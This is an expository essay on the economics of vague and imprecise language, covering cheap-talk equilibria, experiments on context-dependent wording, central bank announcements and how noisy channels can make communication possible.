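Lim and Wu treat vocabulary as one example of a context that the listener can't see. In another example, Bob asks Alice how his talk went. If she has time, she says "it was interesting" if she liked it and offers suggestions if she didn't. If she is in a hurry, she says "it was interesting" either way. Her opinion and her hurry together determine exactly what she says, so Lipman would call her rule precise, as he did with a word that covers height and weight together. But "it was interesting" is supposed to be about the talk, and Bob can't tell from those words whether she liked it.

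Lim and Wu call a language "literally vague" if it is vague in Lipman's sense, or if the limits of its words shift with the context in this way. Here the context affects the payoffs, but the available words don't describe it. They prove that if there are too few messages to describe every state, some payoffs make every optimal language literally vague. These payoffs are common. With two actions, two messages, two opinions and two contexts, there are 16 ways to assign a better action to each state, and at least 10 of them have this effect. With three opinions and three contexts, at least 498 of the 512 ways do.

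Using such a language takes some strategic thought, so an experiment tested whether people could do it. Alice sees a number A and Bob a number B, each drawn at random from 0 to 100. Alice tells Bob whether A is high or low. Bob then tells Charlie whether B is high or low, and Charlie, who hasn't heard Alice, chooses "up" or "down". All three win if Charlie chooses up when A + B is above 100 and down when it is below. If Bob ignores Alice and calls every number above 50 high, they can win 75% of the time. They can win 87.5% of the time if he lowers the cutoff to 25 when A is high and raises it to 75 when A is low. With these cutoffs, Bob calls 60 "high" when A is high and "low" when A is low.

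Lim and Wu recruited 138 students in Hong Kong, who played 21 rounds in fixed groups of three. Seven or eight groups played each of the game's six versions.

| Version | Groups' success rate | Best rate if Bob ignores Alice | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 83.6% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Two actions, Charlie also hears Alice | 81.6% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Two actions, Bob gives commands | 85.7% | 75% | 87.5% |
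| Three actions | 54.2% | 55% | 63.5% |
| Three actions, Charlie also hears Alice | 73.8% | 78% | 78.5% |
| Three actions, Bob gives commands | 51.2% | 55% | 63.5% |

When Charlie had two actions to choose from, the groups did better than they could have without using the context, although the evidence is only marginal for the version in which Charlie hears Alice. In the basic version, the shift in Bob's wording was not statistically significant on its own. With a third, middle action for sums between 80 and 120, the advantage disappeared. When Charlie couldn't hear Alice, he should never have chosen the middle action, but he did so between 24% and 43% of the time, depending on the version and on what Bob told him.

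The versions with commands complicate the case for vagueness. In those versions, Bob told Charlie which action to take, so his messages weren't vague. In theory this language is exactly as good as the literally vague one, and the success rates didn't differ significantly. In the basic game, "B is high" works as a recommendation to go up, phrased as a statement about B. The groups benefited because Bob put Alice's information into his message, and a plain recommendation would have done this just as well. Literal vagueness is useful when people have to describe one thing while the listener needs to know about another. Lim and Wu say their results don't establish that this is why vague language is so common.

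### Searching and learning

Van Deemter drops the assumption that the receiver knows the sender's rule. In his example, one of the Emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond, and a dying witness says only that the thief is tall. If the Emperor takes "tall" to mean taller than average, his men search the tallest 500 in random order and expect to find the thief after about 250 searches. But the witness may have used the word more loosely. If the thief is not among the 500, they should expect to need about 750 searches, compared with about 500 if the witness had said nothing.

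Now suppose the Emperor counts 100 eunuchs as clearly tall and 400 as borderline, and the thief is equally likely to be in either group. If his men start with the 100, they expect to need 50 searches if the thief is in that group and 300 if he is not, for an average of 175. They can do better by searching from tallest to shortest, as long as taller men are more likely to be called tall.

This is good advice for a listener who doesn't know where the speaker draws the line, but it gives no reason to prefer a language without a line. If the Emperor and the witness shared a sharp cutoff, and nothing else pointed to the thief, everyone above it would be equally suspect and the order of the search wouldn't matter. Van Deemter thinks people can't agree on such a cutoff for heights and colours, which makes the vagueness useful in practice. He also considers the objection that the witness should have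 said "185 cm", and replies that listeners would treat that figure as approximate, with vague limits of its own.

Franke similarly argues that, since people's usage differs anyway, a speaker whose own understanding of a word is vague can adjust more easily to how others use it. On this view, only the vagueness within each speaker's head is useful, and it is useful because the word is already vague across the population.

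### Vague words and vague languages

A speaker can gain by using a vague word even if the language would be better off with a sharp one. Égré and colleagues borrow the example of a runner who covers the steeplechase in 11 minutes 12 seconds. If her listener knows nothing about racing times, "very fast" tells him more than the exact time would. "Faster than nine club runners in ten" would work as well, if she knew it to be true. Her choice makes sense given the English she has, but it doesn't explain why "fast" has no sharp limit. Learning can explain why a word lacks one, because newcomers who never find out where "tall" begins will make the word vague, whether or not anyone gains by saying it.

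Contracts may offer a better reason to want vague words in the language itself. They often require "appropriate care" or "all due speed" because the parties don't want exact terms to bind them in circumstances they can't yet imagine. Lipman finds this explanation promising, but he knows of no plausible model of unforeseen circumstances that could handle such contracts. The parties to a contract also rarely want exactly the same thing, so their conflicting interests may explain some of the appeal of terms like "appropriate care".

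Despite the theorems, cooperative speakers need not avoid vague words, because people with limited vocabularies and no exact knowledge of their own beliefs often have nothing better to say. The theorems still rule out a benefit from blurring itself when the sender can give the words any meaning and both parties know the rule for using them. In all these accounts, a receiver would have no reason to refuse an exact report of everything the sender knows if it took neither of them any effort.

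## Why does a biased adviser speak imprecisely even when precise words are available?

Suppose the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game has a bias of 0.12, and every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She has a word for every number. If the receiver believed exact reports, then in state 0.3 she would say "0.42" and he would choose 0.42, her ideal action. He knows her bias, so he should subtract 0.12 from whatever she says. But then she should say "0.54", and he should subtract 0.24, and so on.

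No rule that lets the receiver work out every state from the adviser's message is an equilibrium, however she words it. In state 0.3, she could send the message that the rule assigns to 0.42, and he would choose her ideal action.

She is tempted to tell small lies. A large one, such as claiming 0.9 in state 0.3, would give her a loss of 0.23 if he believed it, far more than the 0.0144 from telling the truth. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's (2024) game theory course at MIT gives an example with four states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the action then misses her ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would overshoot her ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so complete honesty is an equilibrium. When the state can be any number, a small enough lie always benefits her, and imprecise messages remove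 the option of telling it.

### Two words at a bias of 0.12

Suppose the sender can say only "low" or "high", with the boundary between them at 0.5. A receiver who believes her chooses 0.25 or 0.75. In state 0.45 she wants 0.57, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so she says "high". She says "high" in every state above 0.38, because the action she wants is then above 0.5, the midpoint between his two actions. Once he realises this, he lowers his actions to 0.19 and 0.69. Their midpoint is now 0.44, so she says "high" in every state above 0.32. The boundary keeps falling, to 0.29 and then 0.275, but by less each time, and it settles at 0.26.

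With the boundary at 0.26, "low" means that the state is between 0 and 0.26, and the receiver chooses 0.13. "High" means that it is between 0.26 and 1, and he chooses 0.63. In state 0.26 the sender's ideal is 0.38, exactly midway between the two actions, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. In any lower state she prefers 0.13, and in any higher state she prefers 0.63. In state 0.2, for example, her ideal is 0.32. She could lie by saying "high", but he would then choose 0.63, which is further from her ideal than the 0.13 he chooses when she tells the truth.

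The two intervals are very unequal because a sender who wants higher actions has little reason to say "low" falsely. "Low" can therefore be fairly exact, while "high" has to cover almost three quarters of the range.

If the state is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length ℓ, and the receiver chooses the midpoint, his average squared error is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so with intervals of length 0.26 and 0.74, his expected loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. The sender's expected loss is b² higher, as it is under any language.

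| | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver learns the exact state | 0 | 0.0144 |
| "Low" and "high", boundary at 0.26 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

Two words thus remove 58% of the loss that the receiver would suffer from babbling.

### How many intervals a bias allows

The same reasoning works for any number of intervals. Let x, y and z be three neighbouring boundaries, in rising order. The receiver chooses (x + y)/2 for the lower interval and (y + z)/2 for the upper one. In state y the sender has to be indifferent, so her ideal, y + b, must lie midway between these actions:

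y + b = ½ [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2].

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.12, the difference is 0.48, so the interval above one of length 0.26 has length 0.74.

If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and this has to equal 1. The lowest interval has a positive length only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is

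N\* = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For b = 0.12 the expression inside them is 1.60, so two intervals are the most there can be. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, work out the intervals for several biases as a yardstick for testing language models. The last row of the table follows from the formula.

| Bias | Most intervals | Boundaries between them | Receiver's expected loss |
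|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

Even a bias of 0.01 reduces an unlimited supply of numbers to seven usable messages.

The sender cannot do better with a scheme that doesn't use intervals, and Sobel (2007) outlines why in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides. Take any two actions that her messages can bring about, and find the state in which she is indifferent between them. She prefers the lower action only in states below this one, and that action is an average of such states, so it cannot be above the indifferent state. In the indifferent state, her ideal action is b above the state and midway between the two actions. The actions must therefore be at least 2b apart, so only a limited number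 of them fit between 0 and 1. Even with no restriction on her vocabulary, she cannot get a separate response for each state over a noiseless channel. Blume and colleagues found, however, that a little noise would let both parties do better for almost every bias.

Crawford and Sobel proved that interval equilibria exist for a much wider class of payoffs. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof, and the theorem stands. The algebra above is enough to show that these equilibria exist when payoffs are quadratic and states are equally likely.

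Babbling also remains an equilibrium, so the formula gives the most that the parties can communicate, which may be more than they do. Sobel and Crawford favour the equilibrium with the most intervals, partly because both parties prefer it before the state is known and partly because this shared preference makes it an obvious one to settle on. Later researchers supported this choice by asking whether a sender in state 0 would want to prove the state if she could. If the parties babble at b = 0.12, the receiver chooses 0.5 when she wants 0.12, so she would much prefer that he knew the state and chose 0. With two intervals he chooses 0.13, which is so close to what she wants that she has no reason to prove the state. Wolitzky thinks it natural that a sender with an upward bias could credibly admit to the lowest state, and in this game only the equilibrium with the most intervals leaves her no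 reason to do so.

### Exact words, inexact information

"Low" in this equilibrium is imprecise rather than vague, since both parties know exactly which states it covers. It would still be vague under Bertrand Russell's 1923 definition, because one message stands for many states, but Égré and Spector, like Lipman, deny that this is enough to make a message vague.

The sender doesn't have to sound imprecise. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams as her signals. Whenever the state is between 0 and 0.26, she could also announce a random number from that interval to four decimal places. A receiver who knows she does this hears "0.1873", takes it to mean "low", and chooses 0.13. Once there is a conflict of interest, the precise words available to her no longer carry precise information.

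The sender speaks imprecisely because she cannot credibly promise exact reports, not because she wants to hide something. Before the state is known, she would give up the two-word language for exact reports that the receiver could trust, since her expected loss would fall from 0.0496 to 0.0144. But she would not keep to exact reports once she knew the state, and this lack of credibility leaves both parties worse off.

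Evidence could eliminate this imprecision. Sobel notes that if the sender can always prove that the state is at least its true value, the receiver learns the state exactly. A sender in the highest state proves it, senders just below then have reason to prove theirs, and so on down the range. If the sender can prove only that the state is no higher than its true value, no new equilibria arise, because a sender with an upward bias rarely wants to prove this.

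A sender at the other extreme wants the highest possible action whatever the state. She would always send whichever message brought it, so she can't credibly say even "low" or "high". But Wolitzky describes how a seller in this position can communicate if she has two products and the buyer will take at most one. Each product's value to him is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the value of not buying. He buys half the time if she says nothing useful, but if she tells him which product is better, he buys that one two thirds of the time. He can believe the comparison because she wants a sale and doesn't care which product he buys, but he would have no reason to believe her about how good either product is.

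### Why a central bank might announce a range

Stein's *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989) used Sobel and Crawford's model to explain why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made imprecise announcements. Conlon's *Can the government talk cheap?* explains the mechanism. The Fed has a target T for the exchange rate in each of two periods, which the public doesn't know, and a target for the interest rate, which the public does know. The money supply in the second period affects both rates, so the Fed compromises by planning a money supply of T/2. But the exchange rate in the first period depends on what the public expects, and it will reach T only if people expect that money supply to be T. The Fed would therefore like them to believe that its target is 2T.

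The Fed can credibly announce a range for its target T, but not the exact value. If it wants to lie about the range, "it has to tell big lies, rather than small ones", as Stein puts it. The bias here is T itself, so it grows with the target, and the ranges widen much faster than in the basic model. If the first boundary above zero is at 1, the next two are at 6 and 35. The Fed can therefore be fairly precise about a target close to zero, but hardly precise at all about one far from it.

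Conlon doubts that the Fed would confine itself to the ranges on this list. Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, explains the objection with a bank regulator whose preferred level of risk is somewhere between 0 and 1. The bank wants to take 1/24 more risk than the regulator does. In equilibrium, the regulator announces one of three ranges, divided at 1/2 and 5/6. The ranges get shorter towards the top because the regulator wants to understate its preference. If it announces the middle range, the bank guesses 2/3 and takes a risk of 17/24. But a regulator that prefers 2/3 could announce "between 5/12 and 5/6" instead. If the bank takes this at face value, it guesses 5/8 and takes a risk of exactly 2/3. The regulator therefore again gains from a small lie, and the equilibrium breaks down.

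To prevent this, the bank has to react to an unfamiliar range in a way the regulator dislikes, for instance by deciding that something has gone badly wrong and assuming a preference of 1/2. Conlon finds it implausible that a tiny change of wording would make expectations jump like that. Haubrich adds that if many banks with different appetites for risk are listening, their jumps may average out into a smooth response. The result still holds mathematically, since listeners could treat every unfamiliar range as one of the familiar three. But the objection makes the theory harder to apply to central banks, which write their announcements in ordinary language for a large audience. The theory fits better where an institution publishes a fixed list of terms in advance. Credit ratings are an example, and finance researchers have used Sobel and Crawford's model to explain why they are so coarse.

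Haubrich calls the case for imprecise announcements "intriguing, but not entirely compelling". But if it is right, forcing a central bank to videotape its meetings would produce only vague recordings, because publicity would not align the two sides' interests.

A range may be believable when an exact figure is not, although it conveys less information. *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) models a central bank with a private forecast of a disturbance that will lower inflation. The bank wants output above the natural level, which happens when inflation is higher than people expected when they set wages. It would therefore overstate the forecast to lower their expectations, so nobody would believe an exact figure. People can believe an announcement that the forecast lies in the upper or the lower of two ranges. If all forecasts are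 equally likely, the boundary between the ranges is below the middle by twice the amount the bank would like to add to its forecast. For example, if forecasts run from 0 to 1 and the bank would like to add 0.12, the boundary is at 0.26.

But this works only if a rule fixes the growth of the money supply in advance. Without a rule, people expect the bank to create surprise inflation whatever it announces, so it gains nothing by being informative. The rule also stops the bank from adjusting policy to its own forecast, and their companion paper, *When and how much to talk*, concludes that this loss of flexibility can be extremely harmful. Oh and Garfinkel also find that the bank is most likely to want such announcements when its credibility problem is severe, but the announcements can convey little then.

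Real central banks have other reasons to be imprecise. *Reputation for Confidence* (Gati and Handlan, 2025) models a bank that is deliberately imprecise because the public misjudges how sure it is of its forecasts. Internal Fed documents and newspaper texts largely fit the model, except that the Fed responds less to its reputation than it should. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of Treasury markets from 1994 to 2025, which found that they reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. This suggests that the danger of precise guidance is that traders take it too seriously, whereas in Stein's model they would not believe it. The difference may be that some guidance isn't cheap talk. For example, the Fed promised in 2011 to keep rates low "at least through mid-2013", and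 anyone could check in 2013 whether it had.

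## How can a vague language allow communication that a precise one rules out?

Ranges stop helping once the sender's bias is large enough. With quadratic payoffs and equally likely states, a sender with a bias of 1/4 or more can't credibly report even whether the state is low or high if the receiver always gets exactly the message she sends. If the receiver doesn't always get that message, the sender may be able to convey some information.

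### A pigeon that arrives half the time

The best-known example is in the economist Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook *Game Theory*, which describes a sender with an unreliable carrier pigeon. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives payoffs for such a game. The state is A or B with equal probability, and only the sender knows which. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

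| | Receiver chooses X | Receiver chooses Y | Receiver chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Suppose the sender has a telephone that always works. If the receiver believed her, he would choose X in state A and Z in state B. In state B she would then get 0 for telling the truth and 1 for claiming A, so she would lie. She can't convey part of the truth either. In state A she sends whichever message brings the response she likes best, so he would infer from any other message that the state is B. He would respond with Z, her worst outcome, so she doesn't send such a message in state B either. He learns nothing from her calls, so he chooses Y, which gives him 2 and gives her 1 on average.

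Suppose the sender has a pigeon that gets lost half the time instead of a telephone. She releases it in state A and keeps it at home in state B. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses X. If no pigeon arrives, he can't tell whether she kept it at home, which happens in half of all cases, or it got lost, which happens in a quarter. He therefore puts the chance of B at two thirds. Z is then worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 to him, the same as Y, so he is willing to choose Y.

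This gives the sender a reason to be honest. In state B, silence gives her 2 for certain, while releasing the pigeon would bring X half the time and lower her average to 1.5. In state A, releasing it gives her 1 on average and silence gives her 0. Over both states she averages 1.5 instead of 1, and the receiver averages 2.25 instead of 2.

In state A the sender wants the receiver to know the truth, and in state B she wants him to stay unsure. She can't achieve both with a reliable channel, because if she always reported A, her silence would prove B. If pigeons sometimes get lost, silence could also mean that she reported A and the pigeon never arrived, so the receiver stays unsure. Honest reporting also depends on the middle action, Y. If the receiver could choose only X or Z, the sender would prefer X in both states, and no amount of noise would make her honest.

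The pigeon also mustn't be too reliable. If it arrived 90% of the time, a receiver who saw no pigeon would put the probability of state B at 91% and respond with Z. The sender would then do better to release the pigeon in state B as well. Complete honesty is possible only if the pigeon arrives at most half the time, and since every arrival helps both parties, an arrival rate of exactly half is best.

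The idea predates the textbook. Myerson (1987), in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems*, presented an example in which communication needs some noise and credited it to the economist Joseph Farrell. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, cite a similar example that Françoise Forges published in 1985.

### From lost pigeons to vague words

De Jaegher (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Rationale for Vagueness*, connected this kind of noise with vagueness. As Blume and Board explain his point, the parties in an ordinary equilibrium know each other's strategies, so they know which concept each message stands for. De Jaegher models a language in which the parties lack this knowledge by letting random events affect how messages and responses fit together.

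Without noise, the players in the Romeo and Juliet game can communicate only by randomising at exact rates that neither has any reason to keep to. De Jaegher and van Rooij add noise by letting Juliet's messages get lost or misheard. Juliet is then always honest, and Romeo hedges when he hears nothing. The average payoffs in the table follow from the model's error rates.

| Channel | Juliet's average | Romeo's average |
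|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful said | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| No errors, and a fond Juliet lies half the time | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| "I love you" gets lost 55% of the time; "I like you" gets lost 28% of the time and sounds like "I love you" 20% of the time | 0.64 | 2.29 |
| "I love you" gets lost two thirds of the time and "I like you" one third | 0.33 | 2.50 |

With the error rates in the third row, each of them strictly prefers to follow their assigned strategy. A fond Juliet averages −0.08 if she is honest and −0.10 if she lies. This difference is small, but it means neither of them needs to randomise.

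In the last row, a declaration of love is twice as likely to get lost as a declaration of friendship. De Jaegher compares this to a handicap. Romeo can reason that only a Juliet who loves him would accept so high a risk of not being heard. A fond Juliet who lied would sometimes gain a lover's attention, but she would also make Romeo hedge more often, the outcome she likes least. At these rates the two effects cancel, so she is just willing to tell the truth.

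How all this relates to words is less clear. De Jaegher and van Rooij find a different version more plausible, in which random events influence what each party does. Suppose Romeo and Juliet have been on a date. If Juliet is fond of Romeo, she says "I love you" after an excellent time and "I like you" after a nice one. When Romeo hears "I love you", he hedges if he had an excellent time and believes her if he didn't. This sounds like something people do, but in the paper's worked example, his enjoyment of the evening is independent of hers. The evening therefore only replaces the coins they tossed before, and both are as indifferent between their options as they were.

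Noise also helps in Crawford and Sobel's game. Blume and colleagues suppose that the receiver sometimes gets a random message instead of the sender's. With a bias of 0.3, a precise language allows only babbling. With noise, the players can use a single word for "high" and treat every other message as "low". A random error then almost always looks like "low", so the receiver can trust "high", but a "low" may have started out as a "high". If errors occur 13.5% of the time, the sender says "low" in states below 0.133 and "high" in all others. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.3, whereas he would choose 0.067 if he were sure that she had meant it. This milder response makes her willing to admit to a low state, and his expected loss falls to 0.070, from 0.083 under babbling. Blume and colleagues also prove that the right amount of noise gives the best payoff that any communication device could.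 Some noise helps at almost every bias, but the improvement can be tiny. At a bias of 0.12, even ideal noise would reduce the loss by only about 0.1%.

### Words that land near their target

When people misunderstand each other, they usually get the message roughly right. In Blume and Board's noisy language, the receiver's interpretation, q, is likewise distributed around the sender's message, m, a number from 0 to 1. In their simplest game, the state is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. Payoffs are quadratic, so the receiver chooses an action equal to the probability he assigns to state 1 after hearing q.

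In any equilibrium with some communication, the sender sends 1 in the high state. She then wants an action of 1 + b, which is more than he will ever choose, so she picks the message that raises his action most. This leaves only her message in the low state, m₀. If the receiver knows which message she sends in each state, Bayes' rule gives him

a(q) = θφ(q − 1) / [θφ(q − 1) + (1 − θ)φ(q − m₀)],

where φ is the density of the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The higher his interpretation, the higher his action, and it changes gradually from near 0 to near 1.

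Suppose b is 0.6 and θ is 0.75. In the low state, the sender's ideal action is 0.6. In a precise language, if she honestly said "low", the receiver would choose 0 and she would lose 0.36. If she said "high" and he believed her, he would choose 1 and she would lose 0.16, so she would lie. Lying only some of the time doesn't help, because the receiver would then respond to "high" with an action between 0.75 and 1, which she would always prefer to 0. The same is true for any bias above 1/2, because the low sender's ideal is then closer to 1 than to 0.

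Yet she doesn't want him to be sure the state is high. If she tells him nothing, he chooses 0.75, which is more than she wants. She wants to lower his expectations a little, but a precise "low" would lower them far too much. In the noisy language she can send a message slightly below 1. He will often interpret it much as he would a 1, so his average action falls only slightly. Blume and Board prove that some communication is possible whenever b is below θ, and that if θ is at least 1/2, communication is possible only when b is below θ.

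Solving their equilibrium condition numerically for σ = 0.5 gives a low message of about 0.52. The table compares this result with other ways of speaking, two of which would require the sender to make a promise she wouldn't keep.

| | Average action in the low state | Average action in the high state | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Noisy language, equilibrium: she sends 0.52 in the low state | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.158 |
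| Noisy language, if she promised to send 0 in the low state | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.092 |
| Precise language, if she promised to be honest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The noisy language reduces the receiver's loss by about 16% compared with babbling. Before the sender knows the state, she gains as much as he does. But once she learns that the state is low, she would prefer babbling, because his action now varies with a random interpretation, which raises her expected loss from 0.023 to 0.037. She still doesn't pretend that the state is high, because her expected loss would then be 0.057.

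Noise can help in this way only if the receiver starts out more optimistic than even a biased sender would like in the low state. When he is pessimistic, noise can do harm. If θ is 0.1 and b is 0.3, a precise language allows complete honesty, since the low sender's ideal action of 0.3 is closer to 0 than to 1. With a noisy language and σ at 1, Blume and Board find that no communication occurs. Under babbling, the receiver would choose 0.1, well below the low sender's ideal. Whatever low message he expects, she does better by sending a slightly higher one.

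### Making a vague language vaguer

In the equilibrium with a bias of 0.6, the low sender is intentionally vague, since she sends 0.52 when the receiver would prefer 0. Blume and Board can write down the exact message only for b = 1/2, where communication requires a θ above 1/2 and the low sender sends

m₀ = 1 − σ√(2 ln(θ/(1 − θ))),

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number.

The formula comes from a symmetry. At this bias, the low sender's ideal action is 1/2, and her losses depend only on how far the receiver's action is from 1/2. At equal distances on either side of the interpretation that leaves him undecided, his actions are equally far above and below 1/2. Her best message is therefore that interpretation. In equilibrium, he must also expect this message from her, so he must be undecided when he hears m₀.

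Take θ = 3/4 and σ = 1/2. Before he hears anything, the odds on the high state are 3 to 1. An interpretation of exactly m₀ multiplies them by exp(−2(1 − m₀)²). To be undecided, he needs odds of 1 to 1, so

3 × exp(−2(1 − m₀)²) = 1,

which gives (1 − m₀)² = ln 3 / 2 = 0.549, and m₀ = 1 − 0.741 = 0.259.

The only stable low message is 0.259, where the sender's choice matches what the receiver expects. If he expected her to send 0, he would be undecided at 0.225, and she would want to send 0.225 instead. If he expected 0.52, he would be undecided at 0.188, and she would want to send something lower than 0.52.

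This example shows a sender choosing to be vague, but it doesn't show a gain from noise. At b = 1/2, honesty is only just possible with a precise language, because in the low state the sender loses 0.25 whether she lies or tells the truth. If she is honest, the receiver loses nothing. With the noisy language he loses 0.125, which would fall to 0.092 if she could commit herself to sending 0. Noise therefore accounts for 0.092 of his loss, and her intentional vagueness for the other 0.033.

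The low sender becomes vaguer as her bias b grows. Solving for the equilibrium with the same θ and σ shows that she sends 0 as long as b is below about 0.43. She sends 0.26 at b = 0.5, 0.52 at b = 0.6 and about 0.76 at b = 0.7. At b = 0.75 her message reaches 1, and communication ends.

Blume and Board explain this with the "excess demand for vagueness", which measures how much the low sender would gain by sending a slightly higher message than the receiver expects. Suppose the sender raises her message when excess demand is positive and lowers it when it is negative, while the receiver keeps adjusting his response. An equilibrium is stable if a small departure from it corrects itself, that is, if excess demand is positive just below the equilibrium message and negative just above it. A larger bias makes higher actions more attractive to the sender, so it increases excess demand at every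 message. She now wants to send a higher message than at the old equilibrium, and the message at which excess demand is zero moves up.

The result can reverse at an unstable equilibrium. For θ = 0.1, b = 0.13 and σ = 1, Blume and Board find two equilibria with communication, one where the low message is 0 and one where it is 0.27. At 0.27 the excess demand changes from negative to positive, so a slightly larger bias moves this equilibrium down, towards less vagueness. But two people probably wouldn't stay there, since any small departure would lead them further away. Steven Pinker and two colleagues, whose work Blume and Board discuss, also conclude that greater conflict makes speech less direct, because an indirect remark lets the speaker deny what she meant.

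The closed form also implies that the gap between the two messages is proportional to σ. If we halve the noise, the low sender moves twice as close to 1, and the receiver finds the two messages exactly as hard to tell apart as before. At b = 1/2 the receiver loses 0.125 whether σ is 0.5, 0.25 or 0.01. Reducing the noise therefore doesn't make communication clearer unless we remove it altogether. Unlike the pigeon, the language doesn't need just the right amount of noise. But when σ is 0.01, the sender has to choose between 1 and 0.985, and ordinary words hardly allow such fine distinctions.

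### More than two states

With two states, any communication other than babbling distinguishes them more or less reliably. Blume and Board also consider any finite number of states. In equilibria where a higher state never leads to a lower message, they find that senders in different states can share a message only if it is 0 or 1. A sender who uses a message between 0 and 1 shares it with no other sender, and her message is higher than the receiver would like, given how he responds.

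For example, suppose the state is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and b is 0.2. The states are 1/3 apart, so a sender in state 0 would rather claim 1/3 than tell the truth, and a precise language rules out complete honesty. With σ at 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which each state has its own message, provided that each state is ten times as likely as the one below it. The highest state then has a probability of 90% and the lowest less than 0.1%, so the receiver again expects good news. If a sender in state 2/3 sends a message somewhat below 1, the receiver will partly attribute it to chance, so his action falls only part of the way from 1 to 2/3.

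In Blume and Board's example, each state has its own message, but the receiver may still not learn the state because the interpretations overlap. A precise language could also tell him whether the state is one of the lower two or one of the upper two. The example shows only that noise makes it possible to give every state its own message when exact words don't.

Noise can also prevent communication that a precise language allows. Suppose the sender and receiver have the same interests and there are again four states. In a precise language, any four words can distinguish the states. With σ at 0.1, the sender can still use a separate message for each state. With σ at 1, she cannot, because messages close together are too easy to confuse. A sender in the second state wants to move her message towards 0, and a sender in the third wants to move hers towards 1, so only the extreme messages remain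 in use.

Noise may do more harm than good even when there is some conflict of interest. Blume and Board give an example with nine equally spaced, equally likely states, a bias of 0.03 and a σ of 0.3. The three lowest states share the message 0, the four highest share the message 1, and only the two in between have their own messages. If the states run from 0 to 1, neighbouring states are 0.125 apart. Falsely claiming to be in the next state up would then overshoot the sender's ideal by 0.095, while the truth falls short of it by only 0.03. A precise language would therefore allow complete honesty, so the noise only makes communication worse.

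### Who supplies the noise?

All these gains depend on the sender having no better way to communicate. Suppose the pigeon's owner also gets a telephone. In state A she would like to use it, since a call that the receiver believes gives her 2, compared with an average of 1 from the pigeon. He has reason to believe her at first, because in state B she gets 2 by staying silent and would get only 1 by calling. But once she always calls in state A, he can infer from silence that the state is B, and he responds with Z. She then has to call in state B too, so the calls stop meaning anything and both parties are back where they were before they had the pigeon.

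The same thing would happen in the game with a bias of 0.6 if the language contained one unmistakable word for "high". In the low state, the sender loses 0.037 in the noisy equilibrium and would lose 0.16 by using the word falsely, so the receiver could believe it. She would always use the word in the high state. Any other message would then prove that the state is low, and the receiver would respond with 0. She would lose 0.36 from that response, more than the 0.16 she would lose by using the word falsely, so she would start using it in the low state too.

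The receiver could prevent this by refusing to believe the word from the start, but that would mean disbelieving a claim that only an honest sender has reason to make. Noise therefore helps only if everybody knows that the sender can't avoid it. This is a serious problem for applying the model to real advice, because most vague words have precise alternatives. The Joint Chiefs, for example, could have written "three in ten".

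*Mediated Talk* gives an example in which the sender cannot supply the noise herself by choosing at random what to say. There are two equally likely states. If the receiver learns nothing, the sender gets 2. If he becomes certain of the state and acts on it, she gets 0. If he leans towards the right state, she gets 5, and if he leans towards the wrong one, she gets 3. She would therefore like to tell the truth two times in three, which would make him lean without being certain and give her 4.33 on average. But as long as he responds by leaning, she does better to tell the truth every time and get 5. If he expects her to do that, her message makes him certain of the state, and she gets 0.

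A mediator can solve this problem. He passes on the sender's message with probability 1/3 and otherwise picks one of the two messages at random, so the receiver gets the true message two times in three. The sender can now be honest every time, and the receiver's expected payoff rises from 7 to 7.33. *Mediated Talk* describes the mediator as a form of commitment. He lets the sender keep a promise of partial honesty that she would otherwise break.

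Randomising can work without a mediator if the sender is indifferent between her messages, as the fond Juliet is. In *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) contrast the pigeon example, where messages are lost by chance, with games in which randomising is the sender's best response. In some of their games, no information gets through unless she randomises.

Conversation can also produce a suitable lottery. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which the two parties first meet and speak at the same time. Their random remarks jointly determine whether the meeting succeeds, and neither party can change the odds alone. If it succeeds, the sender later reveals more; otherwise she says nothing further. Blume and colleagues also consider a language in which some messages are noisier than others. The sender's choice of message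 then affects the amount of noise, and the outcome can come close to the best possible without anyone setting the noise level.

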